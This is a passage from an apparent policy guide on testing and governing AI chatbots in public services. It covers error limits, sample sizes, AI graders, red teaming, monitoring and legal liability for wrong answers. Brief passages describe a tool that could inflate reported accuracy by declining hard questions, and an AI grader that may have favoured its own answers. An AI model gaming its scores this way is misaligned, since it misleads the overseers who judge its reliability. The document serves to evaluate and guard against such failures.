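In 100,000 answers, these limits allow 10,000 minor errors, 2,000 moderate ones and 100 serious ones. Stating them as numbers of people helps, because "99.9% free of serious errors" sounds much better than "100 people a year may lose something important". The head of the service should approve that number before testing starts. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government teams, recommends recording the highest acceptable error rate at the planning stage. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one the tool already meets.

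How severely an error should be graded often depends on its direction. Giving an appeal deadline a week too late is worse than giving it a week too early, because the person can miss the chance to appeal rather than just having to hurry. Telling an eligible person that they don't qualify for a benefit is worse than telling an ineligible person that they may, because the first can lose the benefit while the second only makes an unsuccessful application. Reviewers should therefore record both whether an answer was right and what it would lead someone to do.

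### What people would get without the tool

Even 100 serious errors might be an improvement if people now get worse answers or none at all. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies should measure their own staff's accuracy before adopting a tool. The US tax authority, the IRS, measures this for its phone line. In 1987 government auditors found that 38% of its answers were wrong or incomplete, and in 2023 the IRS reported that 91.4% of its answers about tax law were accurate. Nobody publishes such figures for SNAP or unemployment benefit phone lines.

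Accurate staff also help only the callers who reach them. When researchers phoned US unemployment agencies in 2021, fewer than 40% of their calls reached a person. If 40 calls in 100 get through and staff are as accurate as those at the IRS, about 37 callers get a right answer, 3 get a wrong one and 60 get nothing. A tool with GOV.UK Chat's scores would give the same 100 callers about 79 right answers and 9 wrong ones. That is more than twice as many of each, so whether the tool is better depends on how serious the errors are and on whether the 60 callers who got nothing would have got through later.

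The comparison can also go wrong if people ask the tool and advisers different kinds of question. In this invented example, the tool looks more accurate overall even though it is less accurate than advisers on both kinds.

| | Tool | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on simple questions | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy on complicated questions | 70% | 82% |
| Share of questions that are simple | 90% | 40% |
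| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 88% |

A service can avoid this mistake by giving the same questions to the tool and to a few advisers using their usual reference materials. It can also put the questions to a general-purpose chatbot and a search engine, since many people would use those instead. The Government Digital Service reports that its own tool, GOV.UK Chat, scores higher than widely used AI assistants on questions about government, but it gives no figures.

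The test also has to record whether people used the tool. In 1989 the IRS piloted software that told phone staff which questions to ask, and accuracy seemed to rise by 21 percentage points. Auditors pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had tested the software better. Users' impressions aren't a good substitute for measuring performance. Ho and colleagues cite a UK experiment in which people with a chatbot took slightly longer to find information but felt the task was easier.

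### How many answers to test

A short test can show that a tool is bad. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the websites of 26 US states and asked each one how to file for unemployment benefits, which documents to have ready, and whether someone who quit because of health problems could qualify. Only 14 chatbots gave a helpful reply about filing, 8 about documents and 6 about health problems. Georgia had advertised that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. When asked the same question, New Jersey's chatbot replied that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which might make someone think they could no longer claim anything.

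Most of the 26 chatbots matched what people typed to prepared answers. Five appeared to use a language model to write replies. These did better, so the researchers gave them 11 harder questions.

| State | Correct | Wrong, partly wrong or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mississippi | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Michigan | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

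South Dakota's chatbot clearly has problems, but Indiana's result doesn't show that its chatbot is safe. Ten correct answers out of 11 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) found mistakes with just 37 questions. A test of that size is good for discovering what goes wrong, but not for estimating how often.

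To measure overall accuracy, a service needs a random sample of answers. If the tool gets a share p of n answers right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error for 1,000 answers at 90% accuracy is about 2 percentage points either way. Testing 4,000 answers would only halve that margin, so 1,000 is usually enough to estimate overall accuracy.

Serious errors are rarer, so testing for them takes a larger sample. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A service that tests 3,000 answers and finds no serious error can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it finds one, it has to test about 4,750 answers in total, without finding another, for the same confidence.

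If a test finds no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of answers tested gives roughly the highest serious error rate the test can't rule out. The Government Digital Service reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from its app pilot. Even if it had found no serious errors, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 450. A small charity that finds none in 200 answers can rule out only rates above 1 in 67.

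Testing 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take an expert 250 hours, more than many services can spare. A service can test fewer answers if serious errors are possible on only some topics. Suppose one question in ten is about evictions, appeals or eligibility, and a mistake on any other topic would be minor or moderate. The service could then test 300 random questions on the risky topics. If it finds no serious errors, the serious error rate on those topics is probably below 1 in 100, and so below 1 in 1,000 across all questions. This works only if the service has identified the risky topics correctly. A question about winter fuel payments might seem routine, yet a wrong answer could leave a pensioner with an unexpected bill. It would be sensible to test a few hundred answers on other topics too, to check that mistakes there are less serious.

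### Answering more or being wrong less

A tool can usually make fewer mistakes by declining more of the questions it is unsure about. The table shows three settings of an invented tool that receives 1,000 questions. The middle setting has about the same answer rate and accuracy as GOV.UK Chat. The last two columns show the tool's score when a right answer earns one point, sending the person elsewhere earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses either one point or nine.

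| Setting | Right | Wrong | Sent elsewhere | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers almost everything | 850 | 130 | 20 | 720 | −320 |
| Middle | 792 | 88 | 120 | 704 | 0 |
| Cautious | 665 | 35 | 300 | 630 | 350 |

It makes sense to use different settings for different topics. The first setting is best for questions about where to send a form. But for questions about an eviction deadline, where nine points seemed a reasonable penalty, the cautious setting is best and the first is worse than having no tool.

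The cautious setting also sends 300 people elsewhere instead of 120, and many of them will phone. A service should report both the answer rate and accuracy, because a supplier could raise accuracy from 90% to 95% just by having the tool decline harder questions.

Abstention helps only if the tool declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. South Dakota's chatbot failed to answer five of its 11 questions, more than any other chatbot tested, but answered only three of the remaining six correctly.

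In the main test of the Open Data Institute's benchmark, 11 general-purpose models each declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of the questions (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). The software that detected abstentions made mistakes on about 0.7% of answers, so for most models the true figure could be close to zero. But the researchers generated every question from a web page that answered it, so the benchmark doesn't show what the models would do when the guidance has no answer. For a service to find out, its own test has to include questions that its guidance doesn't answer.

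### Questions and agreed answers

The best test questions are ones that people have asked a service, with personal details removed. Call notes, emails and website searches are good sources, because most services have them before they have a tool. Experts can write more questions to fill gaps. For the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat, content designers wrote sample questions with ideal answers (Government Digital Service, *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users*, 2024). But experts tend to write clear questions, which are easier to answer than most real ones.

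Majithia and colleagues had an AI model write their 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 government web pages. To make the questions more natural, they had the model copy the style of posts on public forums such as Reddit. Three people then checked a sample of 100. A small charity could use this method to draft a test, but someone who knows the rules should check each answer about a serious matter.

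Two experts should answer each of these questions separately and then discuss any differences. If they can't agree, the tool should probably send the person to an adviser. For each question, the experts can list the facts a good answer must include, any statement that would be a serious error, and the date they checked the rule. The date matters because the answers go out of date, just as the guidance does.

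Official answers can be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared an AI legal research system with a US Department of Labor list of states that have, or whose laws allow, programmes that let unemployed people start a business without losing their benefits. The system found nine of the ten states on the list and five that the list had missed. A test based on the official list would have marked those five as errors. When the tool disagrees with the agreed answer, reviewers should check both. They should also recheck some answers where the two agree, because checking only disagreements can raise the tool's score but never lower it.

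#### Mistaken users and awkward numbers

A good test includes questions from confused people. Ho and colleagues told the five state chatbots that they knew "for a fact" that someone who leaves a job out of dissatisfaction can still claim benefits, and asked for confirmation. None agreed. Four explained the actual rules, and some usefully added that unsafe or illegal working conditions might count as a good reason to leave. Florida's thanked the user and asked what else it could help with. Other test questions should leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as whether the person lives with their landlord, and count the answer as correct only if the tool asks for the fact or says how the answer depends on it.

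The chatbots did worse with numbers and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant must have earned at least one and a half times their highest quarterly wage, but then answered that $7,000 was too little for someone whose highest quarter was $3,000, when the threshold was $4,500. Mississippi's gave a maximum weekly benefit of $275 instead of $235, possibly because a bill that never passed would have raised it to that amount. A service can test for such errors with incomes and dates just above and below each threshold, and use ordinary code for the calculation if the model fails.

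Asking a question once is not enough to test a tool. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the replies to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented old rules as current or gave rules for one UK nation as if they applied to all four. In one case, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. If a tool gives a wrong deadline one time in five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten tests will miss it about 11% of the time.

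#### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, and a service can use them to reject weak models early. But people don't give a tool four answers to choose from, and Nava's chatbot scored nine points lower when it had to write its own. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) describes a test on UK public health guidance with more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers also gave models a manually reviewed subset as free-text questions.

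Before launch, some members of the public should test the complete tool, including its search, its instructions to the model and its screens. The Oxford medical trial showed that results can be much worse when a real person has to describe the problem. Watching what people do next also helps. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep a diary for a week.

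### Marking the answers

The Government Digital Service marks GOV.UK Chat on six criteria. It defines them briefly in its account of the tool's development, and the table adds invented examples of how an answer about an appeal deadline could fail each one.

| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The deadline doesn't appear in any page the search found |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer explains how to appeal but not by when, or the tool declines although the guidance gives the deadline |
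| Factual accuracy | The answer gives two months, but GOV.UK gives one |
| Factual completeness | The answer omits that the month runs from the date on the letter |
| Reliability | The tool gives one month today and two months tomorrow |
| Reputational safety | The answer adds an insulting comment about the department |

Failing each criterion suggests a different repair. If an answer isn't grounded, the team might change the instructions to the model, but if it is grounded and incomplete, the search may have missed a page. The team requires each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. It also avoids writing fixes for particular questions, because these don't work across hundreds of thousands of pages, though a charity with a small collection could sensibly use them for its riskiest questions.

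None of the six measures how much an error would hurt the person affected. The last covers inappropriate or inaccurate content mainly as a risk to the government's reputation. A frontline service should also grade each failure by harm, since an answer that doesn't embarrass the government can still cause someone to lose an appeal.

#### What AI graders can and can't do

The Government Digital Service tried having another language model grade the prototype's answers but relied on experts. According to DSIT, it now uses AI graders throughout development to measure, for example, how many of an answer's statements are correct and how many of the necessary facts it includes. The main advantage is speed, since AI graders can mark thousands of answers within a day of a team changing the model's instructions, which no group of experts could do.

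Majithia and colleagues used a more detailed version of this method. A small Llama model split each answer into claims and checked each one against the facts in the expected answer. The score, which had a maximum of 1, combined the share of claims that the expected answer supported with the share of expected facts that the model's answer included. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average in the main test, at 0.87.

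The exact scores may not be reliable. The Llama model that graded the answers also took the test and came third, ahead of the much more capable ChatGPT 5.2, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score is also odd, given that its answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers. If a typical expected answer has 10 facts, a score of 0.87 means the grader judged that those 10 facts supported about 20 of Claude's 27 claims. The grader may have counted the same fact several times or accepted claims that went beyond the expected answer. The researchers compared 100 outputs with human judgements and found only small differences, so it isn't clear which of these happened.

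The averages also don't show how bad the worst answers are, which matters to the people who get them. ChatGPT 5.2's median score was 0.96, but its mean was 0.81. Scores of 0.96 on 84% of answers and zero on the other 16% would give the same mean and a similar spread.

A service can find out how far to trust an AI grader by giving it answers with known mistakes. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 50 planted serious errors, or 80%, and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers. In a test of 3,000 answers containing three serious errors, it would flag about 62. An expert could read those in about five hours, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000. But the grader would miss some serious errors, so to show a serious-error rate below 1 in 1,000, the service would have to test 3,750 answers and find no serious errors among those flagged.

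An AI grader needs the experts' answer as well as the passages the tool retrieved, so that it can detect when the tool's answer omits an exception. An expert should also read some of the answers the grader passed, because FETCH's AI grader reported an improvement that an attorney couldn't see.

### Deliberate attacks

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make a tool misbehave. The Government Digital Service did this for GOV.UK Chat with i.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to DSIT, the tool was resilient in these tests, but the testers said nobody can guarantee every attack will fail. The 508 failed attempts during the pilots are consistent with a success rate of up to 1 in 170, and later attackers may be more skilled.

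The person most likely to break an advice charity's tool is a frightened tenant who writes "just tell me yes or no" four times, not an attacker. Testers should press the tool in the same way on questions it is supposed to decline, and check whether it answers them. They should also paste in long letters, mix two problems in one message and claim that an adviser has already approved the answer they want.

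### Languages and people the tool leaves out

A tool can meet every limit on average and still work poorly for the people who most need it. Suppose 5% of questions are in Spanish and the rest are in English. If the tool answers 80% of the Spanish questions and 91% of the English ones correctly, its overall accuracy is still above 90%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 50 in Spanish, so the estimate of accuracy in Spanish would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The service should test each main language separately. With 400 questions in each, it could reliably detect a gap of about seven points between two languages.

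Some of the test questions should be exact translations, so that any difference in results comes from the language and not the question. Others should come from native speakers, who may use local names for benefits or switch between languages in one sentence. The same approach works for dialects, for people who make many spelling mistakes, and for people who use a screen reader or dictate their questions. Testers should compare the share of questions the tool declines as well as its accuracy, because a tool that declines whenever the spelling is poor will look accurate while sending people who struggle with writing back to the phone queue.

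Outside groups can run such tests too, but they may have access only to the public version. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses whether to test the real chatbot by hand or build a copy and question it automatically. An auditor can ask a copy many more questions, but should first ask the real chatbot some of them to check that the two behave alike. A service can remove the need for a copy by giving auditors automated access.

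Many people don't have a tool in their language. Researchers at Rutgers University reviewed the SNAP websites of all US states and six territories. Eleven of the 56 sites had a chatbot, and only four of those chatbots supported Spanish. The chatbots often failed to handle nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. Some were hard to find on the page, and only Montana's helped people check whether they might be eligible. The same group's report for the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) describes a New Jersey prototype that answers in English and Spanish from official documents.

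Not having a Spanish chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, since a good Spanish-speaking phone line would probably be better than a poor chatbot. But it is unfair if English speakers can get an answer online in seconds while everyone else has to wait on hold.

Past applications can understate how many people need a service in a given language. In New Jersey, about one in 120 applications for unemployment benefits was in Spanish before the state introduced an AI translation tool. Government Technology's *New Jersey Offers AI Translation Tools to Other States* reports that the figure has since risen to about one in 44. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and some of these people may previously have applied in English.

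### Checking answers after launch

Testing before launch shows only how the tool handled the questions and rules of that time. The Government Digital Service also monitors GOV.UK Chat while people use it, with an automated system that flags possible safety or quality problems for staff to review. Flags help staff find problems quickly, but they can't show how common errors are, because nobody reads the unflagged answers. To estimate the error rate, a service also needs to review a random sample of all answers.

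Checking sixty answers a week would be reasonable for many services. It takes about five hours a week and adds up to about 3,000 answers a year. But the yearly total is meaningful only if the tool stays much the same, and tools can change quickly. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes how America.gov at first contradicted some of the president's claims, including his claim that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days of its launch, it had stopped answering certain political questions, so test results from the first day would have been out of date.

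The service should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search or the documents, and whenever a rule changes. It should record the exact version of each so that it can tell whether a new error came from a new model or an edited page. Full tests take a lot of expert time, but comparing the old and new versions on the same 1,000 questions takes much less, because experts need to read only the answers that changed in substance. If 30 answers have become right and 10 have become wrong, accuracy has risen by two percentage points. One of the 10 new errors might still be serious, so the team should read all of them before it releases the new version.

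Each test should include some new questions. If staff keep adjusting the tool until it passes the same 1,000 questions, its score will rise faster than the quality of the answers people get.

### Correcting people who got a wrong answer

When a service finds a serious error, fixing the tool doesn't help people who have already read the answer and may be about to act on it. They are unlikely to notice the error themselves. In early tests of GOV.UK Chat, some users believed they could spot any inaccuracy, and others thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

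To correct a wrong answer after giving it, the service has to know who received it. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* says that a code linked to each person's sign-in groups their conversations into a history. The Government Digital Service says it does this to let people continue a conversation and to measure use. It could in principle use the same link to show a correction in the app to everyone who received a particular wrong answer.

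A charity with an anonymous chatbot can't do this, and it may have good reasons not to collect names. After each answer about a deadline or eligibility, it could invite people to leave a number if they want to be told about any mistake in that answer. Staff would keep the number separate from the conversation, linked only by a reference code.

After finding an error, staff would search the logs for other conversations since the problem began that used the same page or covered the same topic. If the tool answers 300 questions a day, of which 2% are about the affected benefit, and the error lasted 10 days, staff would have about 60 conversations to read. They should phone the people with the nearest deadlines first. To reach people it can't identify, the service can put a notice on the chatbot's page and tell advisers, who may hear from them.

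### When to switch the tool off

New York City kept its chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it told people to break the law. A service is less likely to leave a faulty tool running if it decides before launch what would require switching the tool off and names someone who can do so at any hour.

If a rule has changed and the documents haven't, the tool should stop answering questions on that topic the same day. It should stop completely if its safety monitoring fails or if nobody is available to receive urgent cases. If a new version fails its tests, the service should go back to the old one. Ho and colleagues note that US federal guidance encourages agencies to write the right to do this into their contracts with suppliers.

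A tool that just meets the limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 would produce about three a year in a weekly sample of 60, so one serious error doesn't prove that the tool has become unsafe. After one, the service can block the topic, find the cause and check similar questions. If two occur in the same week, the service should take the whole tool offline, because a tool meeting its limit would produce two in a week less than once in 500 weeks. The service should also take it offline after a single dangerous error, such as telling someone in crisis to wait.

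Switching off the whole tool would raise calls to the invented helpline from 1,175 to 1,700 a day and leave another 105 people a day without help, which makes it tempting to wait. The tool should therefore let staff turn off one topic at a time, such as evictions or appeals, and show a phone number in its place. That keeps most of the reduction in calls while they fix the problem.

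## Meeting legal duties and deciding who bears the cost of a wrong answer

Correcting an answer doesn't repay what someone lost by acting on it. Suppose a woman on a disability benefit asks a tool how much she can earn. The tool answers from an out-of-date page, she takes extra shifts, and the benefit office stops her payments for six months. The benefit office, the organisation that runs the tool or the company that supplied it could compensate her. In the United States she would most likely bear the loss herself, and in the United Kingdom her chances of compensation are only somewhat better.

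### Wrong official advice in the United States

Something very similar happened to Charles Richmond in 1986, without any AI. Richmond had been a welder for the US Navy until poor eyesight forced him to retire on a disability pension, and he drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned 80% or more of a welder's current pay. When he had the chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel specialist about the limit. The specialist told him that he would lose the pension only if he reached the limit two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the two years to one in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

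Richmond lost his case, *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), in the U.S. Supreme Court by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the Constitution allows money to leave the federal Treasury only if a statute authorises it, and the statute denied Richmond this money. It added that if wrong advice could create a right to payment, officials who disliked a limit could get around it by telling people that it didn't apply. Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument irrelevant, because he thought Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and the case was only about how to administer it.

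The majority also argued on practical grounds that if the government had to honour mistaken advice, it would face endless claims about what officials had said and would protect itself by giving less advice. In the majority's view, this would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

This argument applies only partly to AI tools. A tool can save every answer, so what it told someone is harder to dispute. But a tool that keeps finding an outdated page can mislead thousands of people, far more than an official who misremembers a rule would.

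A service can estimate what compensation would cost. A tool that gives 100,000 answers a year could make 100 serious errors and still meet the suggested limit. If a quarter of the people given those wrong answers acted on them and lost $4,000 each, about as much as Richmond did, compensating them would cost $100,000, or a dollar per answer. Without compensation, they would bear those losses themselves. A large agency could probably afford to compensate them, and would then have a financial reason to reduce errors. A small charity might shut the tool down, as the Court feared.

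The ruling covers claims for federal money that a statute doesn't allow. OPM, the agency that runs federal pensions, has since relied on it to refuse a claim over annual leave. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in other kinds of cases, and state courts have their own rules about state money. US courts have sometimes excused a missed deadline because an agency failed to send a notice required by law.

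Congress can be more generous. Under a 1989 law, if someone doesn't apply for Social Security because the agency's staff misinformed them about their eligibility, the agency treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed or the day they became eligible, whichever is later. This is a good remedy for people who never apply, but the law covers misinformation from "any officer or employee", and a chatbot is neither. Congress could extend the law to chatbots with a short amendment.

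SNAP gives households less protection from wrong answers. Benefits normally start from the date of application, so a family that delays applying for three months because a tool wrongly discouraged it can lose three months of food benefits. If an agency overpays a household by mistake, the household generally has to repay the excess.

### Legitimate expectation in the United Kingdom

UK courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it told someone, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification, and the person must have been open about the relevant facts. The court then considers whether going back on the statement would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

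In the leading case, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority promised a severely disabled woman and other residents that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose. It later decided to close the home, and the Court of Appeal ruled that it had to keep its promise. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), officials repeatedly assured a woman that she was entitled to her benefit payments, which turned out to be too high. The High Court ruled that the department could not lawfully reclaim the overpayment of more than £8,000.

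The department could choose whether to reclaim that money. The doctrine can limit how a public body makes such a choice, but it generally can't make the body pay a benefit that the legislation rules out. The woman who took extra shifts would therefore have a much better case for keeping payments she had already received than for getting the six months of payments the office withheld.

A tool's answer may also fail the first test. *About GOV.UK Chat* clearly qualifies the tool's answers by warning that AI tools can make mistakes and advising people to double-check. It may also matter that the Government Digital Service runs the tool, while other departments pay benefits and collect taxes. In Richmond's case, the board that heard his first appeal pointed out that the Navy, not OPM, had misinformed him. No UK court seems to have ruled on this for a government chatbot.

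Legitimate expectation applies to public bodies, so it usually doesn't help against a charity. A simpler option for someone misled by a government tool is to complain to the department and then to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for poor administration without a court case.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns an airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

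In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt won damages after relying on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The award was C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

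The decision has limited legal force because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings don't bind other courts. In an email to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada referred to its contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might have done better.

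The more important limit for a frontline service is that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a flight. A benefit office or advice charity sells nothing, so someone suing it over a wrong answer would need another basis for the duty. In English law, free advice can create a duty of care if the adviser takes responsibility for the advice and the person reasonably relies on it. The US federal government is harder to sue because the law that allows negligence claims against it excludes claims about misinformation.

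Still, other courts would probably agree that an organisation can't blame its chatbot as if the chatbot were a separate person. A link to the correct page may not protect the organisation either. If it has to pay, it can recover the money from its supplier only if the contract allows this, so it is better to settle this before signing.

### What a disclaimer does

A disclaimer can protect the organisation by making it harder to argue that someone reasonably relied on the answer, and it can defeat a legitimate expectation. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established liability for careless advice in English law, but the bank in that case still won because it had given its advice "without responsibility". The *Moffatt* decision mentions no such warning on Air Canada's chatbot.

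In the UK, however, a business or public authority can't use a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and its other exclusions of liability have to be fair or reasonable. The rule on death and injury could apply when a triage tool tells someone in danger to wait.

A disclaimer also doesn't help the person. "Double-check your answers" is reasonable advice about an office's opening hours, but someone who could check the rules on disability benefits and earnings would hardly need the tool. Telling people what to check is more useful. A message such as "This limit applies from April 2026. Phone us before you take on extra hours" gives the woman in the example a chance to avoid the loss.

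An organisation can also offer people some protection in return for the disclaimer. Since 2021, people who reasonably rely in good faith on the IRS's published answers to common questions have been able to avoid certain penalties, although they still owe the correct tax. A benefit office could similarly waive penalties for anyone who can show a saved answer from its tool. It would need legal authority to do so, but it wouldn't have to pay benefits that the law doesn't allow.

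### Simple answers to complicated law

An answer that sounds accurate can still leave someone with the wrong idea of the law. US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied this problem in government tools. In *Simplexity* (2025), they use the title term for the government explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out its complexity or simplifying the law itself. Their earlier article, *Automated Legal Guidance*, argues that this makes guidance easier to use but less precise, and can lead to wrong legal positions.

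GOV.UK Chat's answer about giving a house to a sister, for example, made a complicated tax rule look like a simple "no". If a taxpayer follows such an answer, the government can still apply the full rule and collect the tax. The government therefore benefits from a cheap, simple explanation while the public bears the risk that it is too simple.

*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) draws on research into US federal tools from 2019 to 2023, before many agencies used language models. Lawsky, in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, explains that the tools in Blank and Osofsky's book use what someone enters to choose among prewritten texts. Officials can review all of these texts in advance. They can't review a language model's answers this way, because it writes a new one each time, but the model can ask about the fact that decides whether an exception applies.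 Whether language models reduce or worsen simplexity, the presentation of complex law as if it were simple, therefore depends largely on whether the organisation builds them to ask.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, drew on this research. In ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), it warns that people who type in details of their situation may assume that the answer takes all of them into account. It recommends, among other things, that agencies:

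- tell people when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and link to the underlying law where practicable
- put people in touch with a human if the tool can't answer or they have trouble using it
- show when they last updated the tool, and keep a public archive that explains the changes
- let people save a record of the conversation with the date and time
- consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should protect someone from a penalty
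- announce prominently, including in that record, if they don't consider themselves bound by the tool's answers.

These are recommendations, so agencies don't have to follow them. The saved record is probably the most valuable of them and among the cheapest. Without one, the woman who took extra shifts can't show an ombudsman or a court what the tool told her. ACUS lets each agency decide the hardest question, whether people should be able to rely on the answer. It returned to reliance in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), this time for written guidance that agencies give to individuals who ask for it.

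A good reply to the criticism of simple guidance is that many people would otherwise get none. ACUS itself counts plain-language explanations of complex law among the benefits of these tools. Hickman (2021) reviews the earlier article favourably in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Simplexity*. She agrees that AI holds great promise for agencies that have to do more with less, but also warns about the drawbacks.

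Suppose 100 people ask about a rule with an exception that covers 10 of them. If a short answer omits the exception and 80% understand it, 72 people get the right idea, 8 are misled and 20 are unsure. If a full answer includes the exception but only 50% understand it, 50 people get the right idea, nobody is misled and 50 are unsure. The short answer informs 22 more people but misleads 8, so it is the better choice unless misleading one person does more than 2.75 times as much harm as informing one person does good.

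These numbers are invented, but they show that neither side is right about every kind of question. The short answer is clearly better when someone asks which form to use. But when someone asks how much they can earn before losing a benefit, being misled could easily be ten times as bad as being unsure, because an unsure person might phone before taking extra shifts.

### Legal advice without a licence

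US states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, often with criminal penalties. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually let anyone give general legal information and restrict advice that applies the law to a person's own circumstances. The Scottish standards make a similar distinction, but in the United States a tool that gives individual advice may be illegal.

Referral tools mostly avoid giving legal advice. Telling someone that their problem looks like a landlord-tenant case and giving them a lawyer's number doesn't tell them what their rights are. The Missouri screening tool's reply that "you probably qualify" is about whether legal aid will take the case, not whether the tenant would win it. A tool comes closer to giving legal advice if it tells someone they have no case. In many states, it crosses that line if it tells a tenant that their eviction notice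 is invalid and drafts a defence based on their facts.

What a tool can do also depends on who runs it. Legal aid lawyers can give legal advice, so an organisation like Legal Aid of North Carolina could in principle let a tool draft advice for a lawyer to check. A helpline without lawyers is more restricted. The rules are looser for some public benefits. For example, a friend who isn't a lawyer can represent a household at a SNAP hearing, and Social Security also allows non-lawyer representatives. A tool for benefits advisers can therefore usually offer more help than one for tenants who have to go to court.

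Upsolve, a US nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice on answering debt-collection lawsuits in New York. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that stopping it would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court set that ruling aside, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's law, and sent the case back. Organisations therefore can't count on free speech to protect a tool that gives legal advice, even if the tool is free and accurate.

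The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, and it can't claim its product performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The problem was that DoNotPay advertised its tool without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer, so a disclaimer elsewhere on the site might not have helped.

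In Texas, software doesn't count as practising law if it clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This rule is easy to follow and lets self-help tools exist, but it does little to protect users, since a bad tool can display the same disclaimer as a good one.

In England and Wales, the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, for authorised lawyers, so charity advisers can tell a tenant that a notice is invalid. Immigration and debt advice are regulated separately. Using a tool to tell someone which debt solution to choose could count as debt counselling, for which an organisation needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority.

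### When the EU AI Act treats a tool as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems with certain uses, which it calls high-risk. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Two of these uses matter most for frontline services. In the first, a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses AI to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits or services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In the second, AI is used to classify emergency calls, set priorities for emergency services or triage emergency patients.

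The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply these rules to many examples.

| Use | Classification |
|---|---|
| Answering a benefit officer's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Ranking applications for social housing or income support | High-risk |
| Assessing how urgent chats with an emergency mental health service are | High-risk |
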